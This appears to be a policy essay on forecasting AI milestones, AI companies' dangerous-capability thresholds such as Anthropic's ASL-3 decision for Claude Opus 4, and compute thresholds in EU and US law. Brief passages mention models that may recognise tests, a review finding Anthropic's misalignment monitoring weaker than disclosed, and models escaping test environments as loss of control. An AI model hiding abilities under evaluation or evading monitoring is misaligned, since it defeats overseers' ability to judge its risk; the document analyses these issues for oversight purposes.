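The data do not show which row is right. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. He also shortened the expected doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new median is earlier than the table's date for a one-year horizon, but the group's model also allows growth to speed up.

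Allowing for real work can matter even more. Naam's 33-fold gap between METR's horizons and those inside OpenAI would add five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Correcting for whose working time counts may still leave a twofold to sevenfold gap, which would add 4 to 11 months.

By August, the group was calling these "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time of writing, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have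 to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

This makes the choice of level less important. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The starting value matters more. If today's uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's February study of developers, the milestone arrives almost a year later than if it is 2. The starting value is also disputed, since METR thought its study understated the benefit and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain.

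The group also tried revenue, and all three metrics gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the level for each metric. Their own medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

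Their main evidence was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged events to be moving at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

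They then made new forecasts using several methods. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Finally, they kept only those of their old model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in these futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times.

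That last calculation is hard to trust. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, something in the model is probably wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR puts the overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times and attributes 80% of the change to AI, so AI's effect could be from 1.2 to 2.6 times. The simpler extrapolations do not depend on the old model, but several use Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is only partly independent.

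The main criticism of every version of the method is that nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, so nobody can check which value of a metric corresponds to one. A longer or smoother trend line does not solve this problem. The forecasters do publish their assumptions, so critics can change a number and see how the date moves, which is better than an unexplained guess. Extrapolation itself also has a decent record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although that result covers questions on energy and weapons as well as AI.

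### Using the two kinds of forecast

Policymakers can check a metric forecast against new measurements before its target date. Cotra had grounds to revise a year-end prediction after seven weeks, because METR's next measurement was already halfway to the predicted value. Policymakers who have planned around a metric can check it each quarter and start work earlier if progress is faster than forecast. But the forecast only predicts when the metric will reach a given value, so they still need evidence about what models can do at that value.

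Milestone forecasts are easier to connect to a decision, since "AI can replace the company's programmers" describes a situation that a government might want to prepare for. An official should first read the resolution terms and ask who made the forecast. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders predict something within six months, it has tended to take six to 18 months.

The early end of a forecast's range is often more useful than its median. In August 2026, the three *AI 2027* forecasters' medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Two of their 10th percentiles were January 2027, and the third was June 2027. If a government had started building a safeguard in August 2026 and needed a year to finish it, the safeguard would have been ready before all three medians, but each forecaster gave at least a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive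 first.

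## Dangerous-ability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A government that needs a year to build a safeguard has to guess when to start. AI companies have tried to avoid setting a date by making if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in a Carnegie Endowment primer. These are promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed versions, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one by February 2025. A company that makes such a promise still has to recognise the ability early enough to have the protections ready.

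### Choosing a tripwire

Companies usually call an ability that triggers their commitment to add protections a capability threshold. They had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), which calls these abilities tripwires, proposed some criteria. The ability should have a plausible link to very large harm, such as a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, and might appear fairly soon. The protections should be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away. The ability should also be described precisely enough for researchers to design a test for it.

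The ability to help fraudsters might not meet these criteria, because early cases would probably lead banks to invest in fraud detection before losses became enormous. Society may not get the same chance to learn from engineered pandemics, because the first one could be catastrophic.

Karnofsky's main tripwire is therefore still the primer's example, a model that can act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The second paper specifies that the user has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money but no relevant expertise, and that the model's advice must be as good as a human expert's. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that could guide a novice through the work would make that expertise available to every user.

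This tripwire describes a milestone, because a model either can replace the expert or can't. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking novices to make and release a real weapon, with and without the model. Companies instead use substitutes, such as quizzes, planning exercises and laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Each substitute produces a number, and someone has to decide which number indicates that the model can replace the expert. *AI 2027* had the same difficulty in choosing the time horizon that would count as an Automated Coder.

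Karnofsky suggested describing the hardest test that anyone could run within about a year, which he called a limit eval. For example, a model might guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Researchers could then design simpler tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that failed the simpler tests would almost certainly fail the limit eval, so nobody would need to run the limit eval.

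### Why easy tests reassure better than they warn

A model that can guide a novice through making a virus should also be able to answer basic questions about virology, so testers can rule out that ability in a model that can't answer them. But a model that answers them well may still be a poor adviser, because making a weapon also takes planning, troubleshooting and practical skill.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and models with that ability pass a quiz 98% of the time. The value of the quiz depends on how often models without the ability pass it.

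| Result | If 20% of models without the ability pass | If 95% of models without the ability pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 0.3% chance that it has the ability | 4% chance |
| Model passes | 35% chance | 10% chance |

When few harmless models pass the quiz, a failure is very reassuring and a pass is a reason to run better tests. Once nearly all harmless models pass, a pass leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at its starting value of about 10%. Only a failure would then be useful evidence, and modern models rarely fail.

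### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model would reach the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, so the threshold would not rise as ordinary tools improved.

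The policy also required Anthropic to apply the stronger protections if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore could not use uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold that it didn't need ASL-3 protections. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected future models to approach the threshold soon. It therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, before knowing whether that model would need them.

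Anthropic argues that a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, or how much it adds to what people can find on the internet. In the test closest to the real danger, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. The groups that also had a version of Claude without its safeguards scored 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4.

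Anthropic divided each group's score by the score without Claude, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

However, the result was too close to the lower bar to rely on. With a control score of 25%, that bar corresponds to a score of 70%, 7 points above the Opus 4 group's average of 63%. If the control group had scored 22%, the uplift would have been 2.86, above the bar. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on both scores. If that describes the spread among participants, the average of a group of nine is uncertain by about 4 points, so the model could have fallen below the bar by chance alone.

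Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that the upper bar, five times 25%, is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached it. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the grading rubric, so outsiders can't tell whether the bar is a mistake.

The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
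|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% points to it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | the experts' average of 22.1% | above the bar, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | match or beat experts on more than 80% | beat experts on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | human level on all four | human level on three |
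| Designing viral DNA that gets past safety screening | a workable design that evades several screening methods | no design both worked and evaded screening |

The virology scores count the best of five attempts. A score of 72% on the second task therefore means that a single attempt succeeds only about 22% of the time, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Counting the best attempt makes sense if an attacker can tell which one worked. On a different set of biology questions, Anthropic used the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. Opus 4 averaged 45% on those questions but scored 81% when graders counted the best of 30 attempts.

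Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models, with no numerical threshold for judging them. They concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold that requires them, but it could not rule this out. In the *TIME* article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called this the first real test of Anthropic's safety policy.

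Anthropic based the decision on its judgement of all the evidence together, and on a rule for what to do when that evidence was unclear, rather than on any single score. Opus 4 scored below the bar in the trial with people and on weapons knowledge, but above the upper bar on one of the two virology tasks. Sonnet 4 scored between the two bars on both virology tasks, at 55% and 64%, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

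Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the tests could not rule it out. A false alarm would also do fairly little harm. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous biological information. Anthropic expected them to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate questions. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which would slow any theft of the weights. Anthropic could remove these protections later if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

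*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, the company raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company can act in time on a threshold and still leave people exposed if nobody checks that its protections work.

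### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated several dangers as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that remained critical. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, treating the system as high in biology and chemistry. It said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a high rating.

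Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets an alert level on its tests some way below each one. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Google did not declare that the model had reached the critical level, but released it with extra safeguards while continuing to assess it. Earlier that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks, and Google had planned to test more often and speed up its work on protections.

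An alert level is Karnofsky's buffer with a number attached. To be useful, it has to be far enough below the danger:

distance = speed of improvement × (time between tests + time to prepare protections)

Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, Google tests every three months, and new protections take five months to build. The alert should then be 32 points below the dangerous score, or at 48 if the dangerous score is 80. If scores rise twice as fast, the alert should be at 16, a score that many harmless models would reach. At that faster rate, testing every month would let Google raise the alert to 32.

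DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more freedom after an alert than its rivals had. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the framework did not tie particular protections to particular levels. If a model triggered an alert before the protections were ready, Google could pause or introduce a more precise test.

These differences make the companies' decisions hard to compare. Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk evaluations for Opus 4 and four, described in less detail, for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro were even less comprehensive. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how o4-mini would do in a trial like Anthropic's. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 after judging it to be below the high threshold. Opus 4 came out five weeks later and had triggered Anthropic's stronger protections.

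Few companies had run a trial with people. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed such a trial only for Anthropic, although Meta had run one on its older Llama 3.

### When the easy tests stop working

A test meant to rule out an ability stops being useful once models pass its threshold, which can happen long before they approach the maximum score. In June 2025, Ho and Berg did not count the image-based virology test as saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. But even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts, so the test could no longer give Anthropic evidence that a new model was safe.

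Ho and Berg nevertheless considered it the most informative of the three public tests that companies used most often. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems and have answers that are hard to find online. In another test, the model must find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third is closer to a science quiz.

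Something similar happened with a programming task that Anthropic used as an early check on whether models could work independently. The threshold was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%, and Anthropic declared that the test was saturated and could no longer rule out that ability. This was logical, because passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model can work independently. But to an outsider, the company can appear to discard a test whenever a model passes it.

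People who doubt that language models add much risk often stress the need for hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which a written plan does not test. A harder test, such as a trial in a real laboratory, would address this better. However, it would overstate the danger if the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if participants had less time and determination than a real attacker. Ho and Berg suggested running such trials regularly, perhaps every six months. Anthropic has since released several leading models within six months, so the results would often describe a model that it had already replaced.

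Companies can also compare each model with an earlier one, which takes less work. In July 2026, Anthropic based its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly on finding it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This reasoning is sound if the assessment of Fable 5 was right. But if a company keeps approving models because each is only slightly better than the last, its models can pass a dangerous level without any single large change. For example, if it treats any gain of less than 4 points as insignificant, ten gains of 3 points would add 30 points without any of them counting as significant. Anthropic gave a similar warning in the Opus 4 system card, comparing the effect to boiling a frog.

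Weak elicitation can also hide an ability. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 without safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores, but the finished model did better on one virology task. Models may also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

Karnofsky had expected much of this in December 2024. He wrote that as models improved, easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor clear signs of danger, and vague thresholds would leave companies wide room for interpretation. If a model also passed the hardest practical test, he thought the company should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous ability and act accordingly. This gives the company a reason to act without proof, but it requires having the test ready before the model.

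### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Companies have revised their promises as well as their tests. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A fixed promise can leave a cautious company behind while its competitors create the same danger anyway. The exception addresses that problem, but it also lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are.

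Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3 of its RSP, which separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the change between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin argued that the new version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP that had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

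Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strong biological safeguards introduced after concerning results in trials with people.

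Fixed thresholds also have a practical advantage: a company that knows which protections it will need can start building them early. The Carnegie primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Managers have less reason to spend money on such preparation if the company can reinterpret its promise later.

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports in which it argues for an overall level of risk. The August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence because the best task-based tests had saturated. A written argument can include evidence that a test score would miss, but outsiders can check whether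 2.53 is below 2.8 far more easily than they can check the report's 186 pages of reasoning.

Three researchers at METR tried to do so in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

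This makes the loss of rule-out tests more serious. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, the case for their safety weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic needs good tests to know when that case no longer holds. The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

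### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Critics have accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments as they become harder to keep. One essay, published the day Opus 4 launched, is titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training a model that reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had some ASL-4 tests but still described its work on ASL-4 dangers as preliminary. About a week before the launch, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Between its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

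Defenders can answer that the early thresholds were guesses. Karnofsky writes that companies published their frameworks quickly and mostly labelled them early or exploratory. Studying every threshold thoroughly first might have taken years, while models kept improving. On this view, a company that never revised its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned.

Changes in the wording of Anthropic's biological threshold support the defenders. In 2023, the threshold referred to a model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". By 2025, it specified who the model would help, with what weapons, and compared with which tools. The later wording is easier to test. Anthropic acted on it when Opus 4 came close to the threshold, even though the model's uplift was below the company's lower cutoff.

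The same defence works less well for changes to the protections. Better knowledge of what a dangerous model looks like can justify rewriting a threshold or replacing a broken test, but it doesn't explain why a company should give up a promise to stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. The better argument for that change is that a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making the world much safer. But competition was already a problem when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the promise would have mattered most when it was hard to keep.

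Outsiders could judge these revisions more easily if companies published, with each new version, what the old one would have required for their current models. If the old rules would have required the same protections, the revision is probably a clarification. The comparison would also show when a revision had freed a company from having to pause.

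## Training compute, revenue and incidents as triggers in law

Laws are harder to change than a company's own safety framework, so legislators have to decide which developers to cover years before they know what future models will be able to do. Legislators in the European Union and California chose training compute as the criterion, which measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. American legislators also use developers' revenue to narrow the group, and they require developers to report incidents.

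### Counting operations in advance

Anthropic could test Claude Opus 4's knowledge of biological weapons only once it had a model to test, and the results left room for disagreement. Training compute avoids both problems. A developer has to plan how many chips a training run will use and for how long, so it knows the approximate total before the run begins. That total also doesn't depend on which questions testers choose or how well they prompt the model.

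The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

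6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is close to a real case. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

| Legal line | Operations | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | 360 times the line |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.6 times the line |
| California: frontier model | 10^26 | 36% of the line |

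The Commission's guidelines set the lowest threshold, as its page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains, and apply it to models that can generate language. The example model would pass the 10^25 threshold after 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

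Estimating training compute takes only simple arithmetic, but an outsider needs the right inputs. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

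### What the laws require

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will be reached. A developer planning a large training run therefore can't wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

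The compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and evidence about a model's abilities can override it in either direction. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. The developer therefore calculates the metric that triggers the EU's rules, but the Commission can override the result.

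California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model on release. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

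California lets each large developer choose the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its own framework. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have thresholds, but a company can pick vague ones or change them later. It must publish any change and its reasons.

*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares California's SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits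 of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### What revenue and incidents add

Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test spares universities and small firms that could not afford a compliance department. Revenue also has some connection to harm, because a company with large sales usually has many users. But it is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world and face only the lighter duties under California law.

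The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, has a similar gap. It counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up would spend five times the required amount and still not count as large, because it has no revenue. Dropping the revenue test would fix this without bringing in small firms, since they don't spend $1 billion.

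Incident reports don't require anyone to predict which abilities will be dangerous. Like a milestone, an incident has either happened or not, and people outside the field can understand it. The weakness is that reports can come late, and how late depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the state laws require actual harm for some kinds of incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, so thieves could hold a copy of a leading model for a year before the developer had to report anything under that provision.

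The FRONTIER Act would require a report as soon as anyone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts four kinds of incident in the bill, three of which do not require any harm. The author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

Reports of near misses give a regulator grounds to act before a disaster. Near misses may also be frequent enough for their count to serve as a metric, but it would be hard to interpret. A company that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than one that does little monitoring, and the total will rise as companies run more AI agents, even if each agent behaves better.

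### A fixed line and a moving target

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations as a way to capture the most advanced models at a given time. A fixed threshold can't do that for long, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this compute halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

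EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, it has halved four and a half times in the three years since. A developer could now use about 4 × 10^23 operations to match the performance that took 10^25 then. The uncertainty interval around the halving time gives a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, all well below the Act's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, so it may not hold for dangerous abilities.

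Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check on this rate. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4's 86.4%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, more than six times as many as DeepSeek-V3's. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall about sixfold in the 21 months between the two releases. One pair of models and one old benchmark can't confirm the rate, but they show that a model below the EU threshold can match one above it on that benchmark.

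Leading developers have also kept using more compute, so the threshold no longer covers only the most advanced models. In December 2024, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Legislators who want to cover only the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold as companies build larger ones, while those who want to cover every model above a certain level of danger should lower it as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26, but lowering it would require a new law. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. Under a more rigid 2025 Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new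 definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

Post-training also weakens the link between compute and ability. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the operations that developers use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but every operation counts the same, however much it improves the model. An improvement that takes little compute could barely change the legal count, even if it raised ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the range that Heim and Koessler cite.

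None of these thresholds counts the computing power a finished model uses to answer a question. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that developers can often make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25, but only for users who can pay for the extra computing. The expense limits how many people could misuse such a model, but it would be a weak safeguard against a state or a wealthy group that needed only a few good answers.

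### The defence of compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, accept most of this, which is why they want compute used only as a first filter. A developer whose model is flagged unnecessarily would then have to complete some evaluations and paperwork but could still release it.

The filter can also work reasonably well even though smaller models catch up, because new abilities have usually appeared first in models built with a lot of compute. If the threshold is a tenth of the compute of the largest models, and the compute needed for an ability halves every eight months, models below the threshold gain the ability about 27 months after the largest ones. Regulators would have that long to learn from the models they cover. If the compute needed halves every five months, the fast end of the estimate, they would have about 17 months. Post-training that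 takes little compute, or heavy use of compute when a model runs, could shorten this further.

But regulators need some way to use what they learn in that time. The Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to have dangerous abilities. SB 53 gives California no such power, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside the law even if tests show that it is dangerous. Dangerous models below a compute threshold may also go unnoticed, because nobody has to test them.

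Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but mostly requires disclosure. SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties, including maintaining the ability to shut a model down. This difference helps reconcile the two decisions, since a crude threshold is easier to defend when the companies it wrongly covers face lighter duties.

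### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

The federal proposals of late 2026 go further than the state laws, because each would give someone the power to block a dangerous model.

| Proposal | When a model could be blocked | Who examines the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | It poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary |
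| Anthropic's draft | It poses an imminent risk of specified harm | Registered private evaluators | A judge |
| MONITOR Act | It lacks approval for release | Independent verifiers | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | It seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

In all four, the final trigger is a judgement rather than a metric or a milestone. The FRONTIER Act uses metrics to decide who is covered. Under the July text, a developer must hire a licensed verifier if it is above the compute threshold, has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, has since released a revised version.

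Under the July text, each verifier proposes its own tests and metrics when it applies for a licence, and must explain how it will keep them up to date. The text itself names no benchmarks. The government must revoke the licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with saturation, which would soon make any fixed list of benchmarks outdated.

The standard that verifiers apply is more troubling, because they ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If they compared only expected values, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 10% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Most people would want a stricter rule when the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers and the losses fall on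 everyone else.

According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would learn about many small incidents but could step in only when it expected a very large one.

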